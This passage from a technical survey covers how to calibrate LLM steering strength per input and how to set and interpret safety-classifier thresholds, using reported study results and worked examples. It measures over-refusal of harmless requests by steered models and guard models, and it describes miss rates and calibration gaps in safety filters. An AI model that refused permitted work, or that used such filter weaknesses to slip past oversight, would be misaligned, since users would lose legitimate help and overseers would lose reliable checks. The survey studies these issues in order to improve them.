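A developer who needs only one target amount can search for the setting that produces it without measuring a whole curve. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, searched for the coefficient that gives a mean coherence of 80. They started with a range from 0 to 10 and tested its midpoint. If coherence was above 80, they continued with the upper half of the range, and otherwise with the lower half. The search stopped once the range was narrower than 0.01, which takes about ten halvings. They then estimated the trait score at a coherence of exactly 80 from the results with coherence just above and just below it.

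This search calibrates the side effect and lets the amount of the trait vary. At a coherence of 80, the average trait score ranged from 46.1 to 99.2 out of 100, depending on the steering method and model. The search was useful to Heyman and Vandeputte, who wanted to know which method produces the most of a trait for a given loss of coherence, but it would not help someone who wants a trait score of 60.

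A search can also target the behavior directly. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B choose between 50 tokens (a made-up currency) for certain and a 50% chance of a larger reward. The unsteered model switched to the gamble when the reward reached about 125 tokens. The researchers steered it to switch at chosen rewards between about 30 and 200 tokens by trying widely spaced coefficients and then halving the most promising range. The switch points missed their targets by about 2 tokens on average.

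The unit in this experiment is easy to understand and needs no judge. But the search continues until the measured behavior is close to the target, so the small error on the same task is partly a result of the search itself. Fan and colleagues don't describe a separate set of test questions for this experiment, so their error can't be compared with the 5 or 6 points in the PersonaDose experiment. When they requested creativity scores from 1 to 10, the resulting scores covered a narrower range. A request for 3 produced a mean of about 4.0, and a request for 9 produced a mean of about 8.2.

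Searching by halves is also more sensitive to noise than fitting a curve. If one unlucky sample sends the search into the wrong half, it never returns to the right one, whereas isotonic regression averages neighboring measurements that conflict. A search has to start again for every new target, while a developer with a calibration map can look up any target in its range.

### A mean says little about a single response

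These behavioral targets are all means over many questions and responses. Jin and colleagues state that individual answers can deviate from the requested score, and some of their published examples deviate widely. The table compares single responses to two questions with the mean scores for the same settings, all from the controllers they had trained further.

| Requested sycophancy score | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
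|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mean on all test questions | 13.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen, one response about modern architecture | 0.0 | 26.6 | 78.4 | 84.0 |
| Llama, mean on all test questions | 10.2 | 38.1 | 60.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama, one response about smartphones and boredom | 14.6 | 83.4 | 85.9 | 84.3 |

On Llama, the mean score for a request of 40 was within two points of 40, but the response about smartphones scored 83.4 and began by agreeing completely with the user. Raising the request from 40 to 80 hardly changed the score for that question. The researchers chose their examples for readability, so the table doesn't show how common such gaps are.

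Responses far from the requested amount could be very common, since the mean is 40 even if half of the responses score 80 and the rest score 0. This is most likely to happen with intermediate requests, because a mean near 0 or 100 forces most responses to be near it too. If each question has its own threshold at which the answer becomes fully flattering, as prompts may have for refusal, a higher setting produces more fully flattering answers and no mildly flattering ones. The calibration map would look the same if every answer had changed gradually.

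This matters when the harm comes from extreme responses. A company that wants a slightly warmer assistant might request an average sycophancy score of 20 and get a model that flatters one user in five without restraint. It could instead use the same six steps to calibrate the share of responses that score above 80, and request a share of at most 1%. That would take many more responses, because if the true share were 1%, a sample of 100 would include no such responses more than a third of the time.

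## Does a setting mean the same thing on every input?

The same steering coefficient usually has different effects on different inputs, and on some it does the opposite of what the developer intended. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered a model toward 36 behaviors at a coefficient of 1. Answers moved toward the target behavior on average, but moved away from it on about a third of the test questions. Several newer methods therefore set the strength separately for each input.

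### Three ways inputs can differ

When a model chooses between two answers, its response on a single input is often close to a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds on input i = bᵢ + aᵢ · α

Here α is the steering coefficient, bᵢ is the starting log-odds of input i, and aᵢ is its slope. Inputs can differ in starting log-odds, in slope, or in the sign of the slope. The table shows four made-up prompts.

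| Prompt | Starting log-odds | Slope | Probability at coefficient 0 | Probability at coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 2 | 1.8% | 50% |
| B | −1 | 2 | 26.9% | 95.3% |
| C | −1 | 0.5 | 26.9% | 50% |
| D | −1 | −1 | 26.9% | 4.7% |
| Average | | | 20.6% | 50% |

Steering adds 4 to the log-odds of the behavior on both input A and input B, but the probability on A reaches only 50% because it started lower. Input C starts at the same point as B but responds only a quarter as strongly. Steering makes the behavior less likely on input D. Someone who saw only the averages would think the intervention had worked well.

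A and C both end at 50%, but raising the coefficient to 3 would take A to 88% and C to only 62%. It would also reduce D further, to 1.8%. A developer can tell these cases apart only by running each prompt at several coefficients, including zero.

### Steep curves with a shallow average

Averaging can also hide how abruptly each input responds. Suppose five prompts all have a slope of 6, so that on each one the model goes quickly from almost never showing a behavior to almost always showing it. The prompts reach 50% at coefficients of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5.

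| Coefficient | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 100% | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 5% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 5% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 99% |

Each prompt goes from 10% to 90% within 0.73 units of the coefficient, while the average across prompts takes 4 units. A logistic curve fitted to the averages would have a slope of about 1, instead of the slope of 6 that each prompt has, so it would describe none of the prompts. At a coefficient of 2, the average is 40%, but every prompt is either at or below 5% or at or above 95%.

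Increasing the setting from 2 to 3 makes the behavior much more likely on prompt 3 but barely affects the other prompts. As with a calibration map, the averages could look the same if every prompt had responded gradually, so a developer might read them as showing that the increase makes the behavior moderately more likely on every prompt.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early steering studies mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, instead measured the slope of the log-odds separately for each question. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 on 40 datasets of two-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and goals.

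In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which Tan and colleagues call anti-steerability. In some datasets, the slopes formed two clusters, one of which was sometimes negative, so the average described neither cluster. These results contradict the assumption in Bigelow and colleagues' formula that a coefficient shifts the log-odds equally on every prompt.

Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers had randomly assigned the desired answer to A or B, so the vector should not have favored either letter. But a dataset about accepting correction was easier to steer when the desired answer was B, and one about self-awareness was easier to steer when it was A. This bias explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. A slope measured on such questions may therefore reflect the answer's letter as well as the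 behavior.

Braun and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat again, building each vector from 250 questions and testing it on 500 others. The share of answers that moved in the wrong direction ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset, so in the worst case the vector did no better than chance.

They also tried seven types of training prompt to make the vectors more reliable. The prompts differed in whether they contained an instruction, five examples, or the answer itself. All seven types produced vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly best, but vectors for the same behavior could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Since the same datasets tended to be hard to steer with every type of prompt, better prompts alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

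### What predicts unreliable steering?

Braun and colleagues found two warning signs in the activations used to build a steering vector. One is disagreement between the training pairs. Each pair consists of a question with the desired answer and the same question with the undesired one, and the steering vector is the average difference between their activations. When the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and fewer reversed effects.

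The other warning sign is overlap between the two groups of activations along the steering vector. The researchers measured their separation with the discriminability index:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½ · (variance₊ + variance₋))

If the group means are 2 units apart, a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group gives a d′ of 4, and a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1. Datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer and had fewer reversals.

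The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) adds that the model's activations for the two answers often overlapped along the averaged steering vector, even when a linear classifier could separate them along another direction. Braun concludes that one fixed direction is too simple for some behaviors.

Vector length may explain part of the link between agreement and the size of the effect. Arrows that point in similar directions don't cancel when averaged, so the resulting vector is longer and a coefficient of 1 pushes harder. Length explains the reversals less convincingly, because a harder push in the same direction would not normally change which way an answer moves.

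The link with agreement also holds beyond Llama 2. Bhattarai and Alhanai found correlations between 0.63 and 0.82 in six newer models.

But Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relationship between separation and success. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, from punctuation habits to impersonating Albert Einstein, at coefficients from 1 to 20. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Across the behaviors, the correlation between separation and mean trait score was −0.045.

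The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Bas and Novak used the difference between positive and negative examples without dividing it by the variation within each group. They also measured the final trait score rather than the change from the unsteered model. That score depends on how strongly the model already shows the trait and on how soon steering ruins the text. Mean coherence was 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 under prompting.

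The type of behavior mattered more in their results. For personality traits, steering had a mean score of 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 from prompting the same model. For public figures, steering scored 51.4, far below the 89.1 from prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply the facts and vocabulary needed to imitate a specific person. The best coefficient also varied. Most traits weakened as the coefficient rose, while a few, mainly formatting, benefited from stronger steering. These are averages for each behavior, so they don't show how much individual questions differed.

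### One coefficient shared by every input

If inputs respond differently, a coefficient that improves the average can still make most of them worse. Zhang and colleagues found this in a follow-up to their experiment with "is" and "are" sentences, when they chose one coefficient using other inputs and applied it to all the test inputs. In the original experiment, a separate coefficient for each input had nearly closed the gap in logits between an alternative intervention's effect and the reference's.

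| Model | Mean gap before scaling | Mean gap with a shared coefficient | Inputs on which the gap grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.876 | 0.704 | 216 of 346 (62%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.561 | 0.313 | 24 of 64 (38%) |

In the larger model, the mean improved because a minority of inputs improved by much more than the others worsened. Even the best of nine shared coefficients, picked with hindsight, left a larger mean gap than separate coefficients did.

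These edits differ from ordinary steering vectors, and a larger gap means only that the two interventions agree less, not that the model's answer is worse. But with any control, the mean can improve while some inputs get worse. A developer who reports a mean improvement should also report how many inputs got worse.

### Choosing the strength for each input

Methods that adapt to the input need some signal of how much steering each input requires. The simplest methods use that signal as a switch. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built one vector for refusal and another, called a condition vector, for harmful requests. Their code measures how closely the model's activation aligns with the condition vector. If the alignment falls on the chosen side of a threshold, the code adds the refusal vector at full strength. Otherwise it adds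 nothing.

They tested this on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. In Qwen 1.5, refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, they rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt instead made the models refuse harmless requests much more often as well.

*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) introduces MERA, a method that varies the size of the push. A linear probe predicts the model's error, defined as one minus the probability of the correct answer, and MERA applies the smallest push that lowers the predicted error to a threshold. *RAPTOR* uses the same kind of rule to reach a target probability. With a threshold of 0.3, an activation with a predicted error of 0.9 gets a push three times as long as one with a predicted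 error of 0.5, and an activation with a predicted error of 0.2 gets none.

Hedström and colleagues choose the threshold on a separate set of questions and require the gain in accuracy to exceed a margin that allows for chance. With ten candidate thresholds, 1,000 questions and 99% confidence, the margin is about 6 percentage points. If no threshold produces a large enough gain, MERA leaves the model unsteered. This protects average accuracy on similar questions, but individual answers can still get worse.

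*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) introduces DSAS, which can adjust the strength of almost any steering method at each token. A classifier estimates the probability that the token's activation comes from undesired text, such as toxic text, and DSAS multiplies the steering push by that probability. A token at 0.9 gets nine times the push of a token at 0.1. The researchers trained the classifiers on only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences.

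They compared the methods on prompts that tend to produce toxic text and reported the lowest toxicity each method reached without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%.

| Toxicity of the output | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Difference-of-means vector, fixed strength | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
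| Difference-of-means vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| Probe direction, fixed strength | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| Probe direction with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| Conditional steering | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

DSAS lowered toxicity for both kinds of vector in all three models. MERA, which also steers along a probe's direction, did better than the fixed-strength version in every model. Conditional steering did well in the Qwen models but left much more toxicity in Gemma than either fixed-strength method. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced DSAS, and it reports only average toxicity, so it doesn't show whether the effects became more similar across inputs.

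Adapting the strength can also help a model admit that it doesn't know. Sadeghi and Becker compared fixed and probe-gated steering at strengths that made the model abstain equally often on questions it had answered correctly. On questions where the model gave varying wrong answers, gated steering raised abstention by 29 percentage points in Llama, compared with 25 for fixed steering. The increases were 25 and 12 points in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma. *Dr. No* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that process images, but takes the signal from the model's own abstention features instead of a separately trained probe.

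These methods depend on the quality of the signal. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports an attempt to correct a model's answers to medical questions, using a probe's estimate of whether the model was right to guide steering. On 300 questions, three versions of the steering rule raised accuracy by 0.3, 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points. The best version corrected 45 wrong answers but made 37 right answers wrong. The probe put the chance of a correct answer below 50% at more than 93% of the intermediate tokens, so it could hardly pick out the ones that needed steering.

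A signal may also be unreliable on inputs unlike its training data. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two signals. One weakens the push when an activation already aligns with the desired behavior. The other weakens or stops it when the prompt doesn't resemble the examples used to build the method. For instance, a math problem might happen to align with the "untruthful" direction without being the kind of input the steering was meant to correct.

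### Equal push and equal outcome

A control can be called consistent if it changes the behavior by the same amount on every input, or if it brings the behavior to the same level on every input. It can't do both when inputs start at different levels. For some behaviors, reaching the same level on every input would be a mistake, since a model should not, for example, refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often.

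Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 60% of the time and a harmless one 2% of the time. The table compares three rules, with pushes measured in log-odds.

| Rule | Push on harmful request | Refusal of harmful request | Push on harmless request | Refusal of harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal push | 2 | 92% | 2 | 13% |
| Equal outcome | 1.8 | 90% | 6.1 | 90% |
| Push only if harmful | 2 | 92% | 0 | 2% |

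The equal-outcome rule pushes hardest on the harmless request because the model was right not to refuse it. The equal-push rule does less damage but still causes many needless refusals. A developer would want the third rule, which equalizes neither the push nor the outcome. Conditional steering follows this rule.

Equal outcomes make more sense for errors. MERA brings every activation above its threshold down to the same predicted error, and developers rarely have a reason to want more mistakes on one question than on another. Equal outcomes also make sense for inputs that should be treated the same way. A developer might want a model to refuse a weapons request equally often whether the user asks politely or rudely, and could apply a stronger intervention to whichever wording gets fewer refusals.

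A developer therefore has to decide which inputs belong together before choosing a rule, and the signal will misclassify some of them. With conditional steering, a harmful request on the wrong side of the threshold is not steered, while steering every input equally would have made the model somewhat more likely to refuse it. A harmless request on the wrong side is steered toward refusal at full strength. Lee and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score on their training prompts, but a developer who considers a missed harmful request much worse than a needless refusal would choose a different one.

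## What does a safety classifier's threshold mean in practice?

A safety classifier's threshold determines which scores lead to a block, but not how many harmful or harmless texts get those scores. At a threshold of 0.5, one guard model (a model that screens text for harm) blocked 2% of a set of harmless prompts and another blocked 72%. To know a threshold's effect, a developer has to measure both the share of harmless texts the system blocks (the false-positive rate) and the share of harmful texts it lets through (the miss rate).

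### From a score to a block

Many safety classifiers are language models trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) applies softmax to the logits of those two words at the first token of the answer, and blocks the text if the probability of "unsafe" is at or above the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 therefore blocks a text when the logit for "unsafe" is at least as high as the logit for "safe". At a threshold of 0.7, the logit for "unsafe" must be at least 0.85 higher, while at 0.3 it can be up to 0.85 lower.

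This calculation doesn't tie the logits to a fixed amount of harm. They depend on the guard's training, so two guards can give the same text very different scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards at a threshold of 0.5. One test used harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Six others mixed safe and unsafe texts, and the table gives the average F1 score on those six.

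| Guard | Harmless prompts blocked | Average F1 on mixed texts |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 78.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 75.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 26.7% | 82.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 31.9% | 80.0 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 70.1 |

Even within the Granite Guardian family, the same threshold blocked 27% of the harmless prompts with one model and 72% with another. A low F1 score can also come from a badly placed threshold instead of a poor guard. On one dataset, ShieldGemma 2B scored 90.9 out of 100 on a threshold-independent measure of how well a guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones. Its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 26.2, so a lower threshold would probably have caught far more unsafe texts.

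A developer who replaces a classifier should expect to change the threshold too. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) covers six models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold across the models, and one model's F1 fell by 28 points when it ran at another model's threshold.

The error rate also varies with the kind of text, even when the guard and threshold stay the same. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, ran one guard at a threshold of 0.5 on nine safety datasets. The guard wrongly flagged 6.7% of the safe texts in one dataset and 44.1% in another.

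### Can the score be read as a probability?

A threshold would be easier to interpret if the classifier's scores were calibrated probabilities, meaning that they matched the observed frequencies of harmful text. About 80% of the texts that a well-calibrated classifier scores at 0.8 are harmful.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the guard's verdicts into bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

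ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a guard gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 verdicts with 60% confidence, of which 65% are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8%.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, a guard that screens a model's answers without writing out any reasoning. Temperature scaling, which divides the guard's log-odds by a single fitted constant, lowered the ECE to 1.5%.

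Because an average can obscure the errors that matter most to a developer, Lek and colleagues also counted overconfident errors, which are wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would not prevent an overconfident false alarm, because the harmless text scores above 0.9.

Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, makes fewer such errors than the other leading guards. It hides parts of a text and tests which label, "safe" or "unsafe", better helps it fill in the missing words. Its verdict depends on the whole text, while other guards often give near-certain verdicts based on a single suspicious phrase. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard.

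A classifier that is well calibrated on one kind of text may be poorly calibrated on another. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that the original Llama Guard had an expected calibration error of 10.5% on answers written by Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers written by Solar.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The share of its flags that are correct depends on how common harmful requests are, which is called the base rate. The table shows the results for a million requests.

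| Harmful requests | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Flags per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 2.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 12.1 |

The classifier and its threshold are the same in every row. When harmful requests are rare, even a small percentage of the harmless ones outnumbers them. A reviewer would have to read about 12 flagged requests to find each harmful one.

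Harmful requests can be rarer in real traffic than in test data. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) started from 21,012 unique prompts that people had sent to a Taiwanese chatbot. Automated filters selected 930 for human review, and annotators labeled 48 unsafe. That is about 0.2% of the original prompts, although the true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the rest. After the researchers added forum posts and generated examples, 7.2% of their final dataset was unsafe. About 87% of the flags from the classifier above would be correct on that dataset, but only about 17% would be correct on the original prompts.

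In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on email. They trained BERT, a small language model, to detect phishing and spam, and it wrongly flagged 0.8% of legitimate messages. About half of the test emails were phishing or spam, and 99.2% of the flags were correct. When the researchers reduced that share to 2%, only 70.7% were correct.

The base rate affects calibration as well. LLaDA-Guard converts scores into probabilities on the assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Under that assumption, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is harmful. If only 1 text in 1,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

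A developer should therefore report the false-positive rate on real traffic, the miss rate, and the number of flags per true case. The false-positive rate is fairly easy to estimate, because almost any random sample of traffic consists mostly of harmless texts. The miss rate is much harder to measure. In the last row of the table, only about 1 in 9,900 of the requests that pass is harmful, so reviewers would have to read thousands to find one miss. A developer usually has to estimate the miss rate on a separate collection of harmful texts, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that collection represents the harmful texts in real traffic.

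### What remains at a strict false-positive budget

Many developers set a false-positive budget, the highest false-positive rate they will accept, and raise the threshold until the classifier meets it. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier that Chegini and colleagues tested caught an average of 76.9% of unsafe texts but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. With the threshold raised to keep false positives at 1%, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe texts.

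That guard wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When the researchers had it answer directly, it caught 40.0% of unsafe texts at the same budget, even though reasoning had improved its overall accuracy. Reasoning pushed scores toward 0 or 1, even when they were wrong. In one example, the guard's estimated probability that a safe prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Combining the scores from both modes kept most of the benefits of each.

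Na found an even more extreme case in GuardReasoner-VL-3B, the reasoning guard compared with ResponseGuard. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at 0 or 1, and when limited to a 1% false-positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful texts it catches). If, for instance, 5% of harmless texts score exactly 1, a threshold of 1 blocks that 5% and any higher threshold blocks nothing, so no threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

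Scores with few distinct values cause a similar problem. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. Raising the false-positive budget from 1% to 5% changed nothing for Claude, whose actual false-positive rate was 0.8% at both settings. At a budget of 10%, the rate rose to 6.0%. Averaging three randomly sampled answers gave GPT-4o more varied scores and raised its detection rate to 73.2%, from 28.5% with a single sampled answer, while false positives stayed at about 0.5%.

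A threshold's effect also depends on how often the system checks a text. ResponseGuard can check an answer after every sentence and stop it as soon as the score reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were complete, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Repeated checking may partly explain these false alarms. If every check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an answer with ten sentences would have a 9.6% chance of at least one. A developer who screens text this way should report the false-positive rate per answer, not per check.

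### Separating sensitivity from willingness to flag

Two classifiers can have different error rates because one is better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones, or because one is simply quicker to flag. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, measures these separately. Sensitivity is the d′ that Braun and colleagues used for steering vectors, here the separation between the scores of harmful and harmless texts. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. Both can be calculated from the hit rate H (the share of harmful texts flagged) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of harmless texts flagged):

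d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. Both formulas assume that the two groups of scores follow normal curves with equal spread. A positive c means that the classifier is biased toward not flagging. The table shows how moving the threshold would affect the classifier from the base-rate example.

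| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 3.61 | 1.29 |
| 1% | 90% | 3.61 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 97.5% | 3.61 | −0.16 |

Changing the threshold changes a classifier's criterion but not its sensitivity. If a new version of a guard blocks more at a threshold of 0.5, it may be better at recognizing harm or it may only block more readily, and we can't tell which from the number of blocks alone.

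*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to models deciding whether to act. On a test of when to call a tool, Gemma-2-9b was 65% accurate and Phi-3.5-mini was 64% accurate. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most questions, including many where it should not have.

To compare criteria between models, the researchers wrote 1,880 questions about physical situations, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored each action from −3 to 3 by how much it would harm or help. They fitted a logistic curve to each model's rate of answering yes, using the slope as the sensitivity and the score where the curve crosses 50% as the criterion. Without reasoning, 18 of the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate well answered yes too rarely. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria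 of 2.18 and −1.10, so an update can turn a model that answers yes too rarely into one that does so too often.

The exact crossing points warrant some caution. Most models' answers depended on whether an action helped or harmed, but hardly on how much. For 9 of the 21 models, the rate of yes answers never reached 50%, so the crossing point exists only on the fitted curve. A few models also seemed reluctant mainly because they were biased toward the word "No".

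Dong and colleagues then steered five models toward answering yes and measured the effect on the tool-calling test.

| Model | Tool calls before | Tool calls after | c before | c after | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 60% | −0.18 | −0.32 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.01 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 24% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 37% | 55% | 0.39 | −0.13 | −3.2 |
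| Phi-4 | 57% | 59% | −0.30 | −0.33 | −3.8 |

The criterion moved toward acting in all five models, while accuracy changed little or fell. The researchers considered only steering strengths that kept sensitivity (d′) within 25% of its original value, so the table is not evidence that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged. In a larger set of 16 models, the criterion shifted significantly in 11, but only 4 passed both control tests. One test compared the steering vector with random directions, and the other removed any overlap with directions for traits such as refusal.

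Training four models to imitate their own steered copies provides better evidence that criterion and sensitivity can change separately. On new questions, the models' criteria moved toward acting, but their sensitivity did not change significantly.

Steering can work much like a classifier's threshold. If a refusal vector raises refusals of harmful requests, a developer should also measure refusals of harmless ones. Otherwise, a model that just refuses more requests of every kind could appear to have become better at recognizing harm.

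### Scores for severity

A classifier's probability of harm does not measure how serious the harm would be. A classifier may assign a probability of 0.99 to a mildly insulting message and only 0.6 to one that gives instructions for a weapon. Raising the threshold to 0.7 to make the system more permissive would then let the instructions through and still block the insult.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a guard to score severity from 0 to 100. Its scoring guide divides the scale into five bands, from benign to extreme. A developer can use a cutoff of 20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate or 60 for loose, or fit a cutoff to a small set of labeled examples. The table compares FlexGuard at these fixed cutoffs with Qwen3Guard, whose probability threshold the researchers refitted for each level of strictness.

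| Level | Texts allowed | FlexGuard cutoff | FlexGuard F1 on prompts | Qwen3Guard F1 on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Benign only | 20 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| Moderate | Benign and low severity | 40 | 83.6 | 75.2 |
| Loose | Benign to moderate severity | 60 | 76.6 | 67.1 |

Qwen3Guard did better under the strict policy but fell well behind under the others. A new threshold could not make up for scores that followed severity too loosely. FlexGuard's cutoffs still describe a setting rather than its effect. Half of the texts in this test were benign, a much smaller share than in most real traffic, and Ding and colleagues advise users to recalibrate the thresholds for their own policies and contexts.

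The commercial moderation tools of OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock similarly compare a risk score with a preset threshold, according to *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI warns that any cutoff a developer sets on its scores may need recalibration after upgrades.

Named levels can be even more ambiguous than numbers. OpenGuardrails lists thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as low, medium and high, and the high threshold blocks the least. It also describes low, medium and high sensitivity, where high sensitivity blocks the most. An administrator told only that the system is set to "high" could expect the opposite of what it does.

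### Setting a threshold from held-out data

A developer can choose a threshold to meet a stated error rate without assuming that the scores are calibrated. One method is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. For a false-positive budget, it works as follows:

1. Fix the classifier, including any prompt it uses.
2. Collect harmless texts from the traffic it will face, leaving out any used to train it.
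3. Score these texts.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which (number flagged + 1) / (number of texts + 1) is no higher than the budget.

With 2,000 texts and a budget of 1%, the threshold may flag at most 19 of them, since 20 / 2,001 is just under 1%. If a new harmless text comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 2,001 texts. Its chance of ranking in the top 20, where it would be flagged, is therefore just under 1%, whatever the scores mean. Tied scores can only make the threshold flag fewer texts. A 1% budget requires at least 99 texts, because with n texts the chance is calculated as at least 1 / (n + 1), even if the threshold flags none of them.

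The general rule covers any error that cannot increase as the setting becomes more cautious:

n / (n + 1) · (average error on the held-out texts) + B / (n + 1) ≤ budget

Here n is the number of held-out texts, and B is the largest possible error on a single text. The developer chooses the least cautious setting that satisfies the rule, which keeps the expected error on the next text within the budget. The same method can limit misses if the held-out texts are harmful and the developer lowers the threshold instead of raising it. With 199 harmful texts and a budget of 10%, the classifier may miss at most 19 of them.

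A classifier's threshold always meets this condition, because raising it never flags more texts, but a steering coefficient may not meet it, because the refusal rate can rise and then fall as the coefficient increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee can fail badly in such cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the approach to these cases by requiring the procedure to be stable, meaning roughly that one additional example has little effect on the result.

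Bista and colleagues compared this kind of threshold with one tuned on validation data in the usual way. The target for both was at most 1% false positives.

| Classifier | False positives, usual threshold | Detection, usual threshold | False positives, conformal threshold | Detection, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
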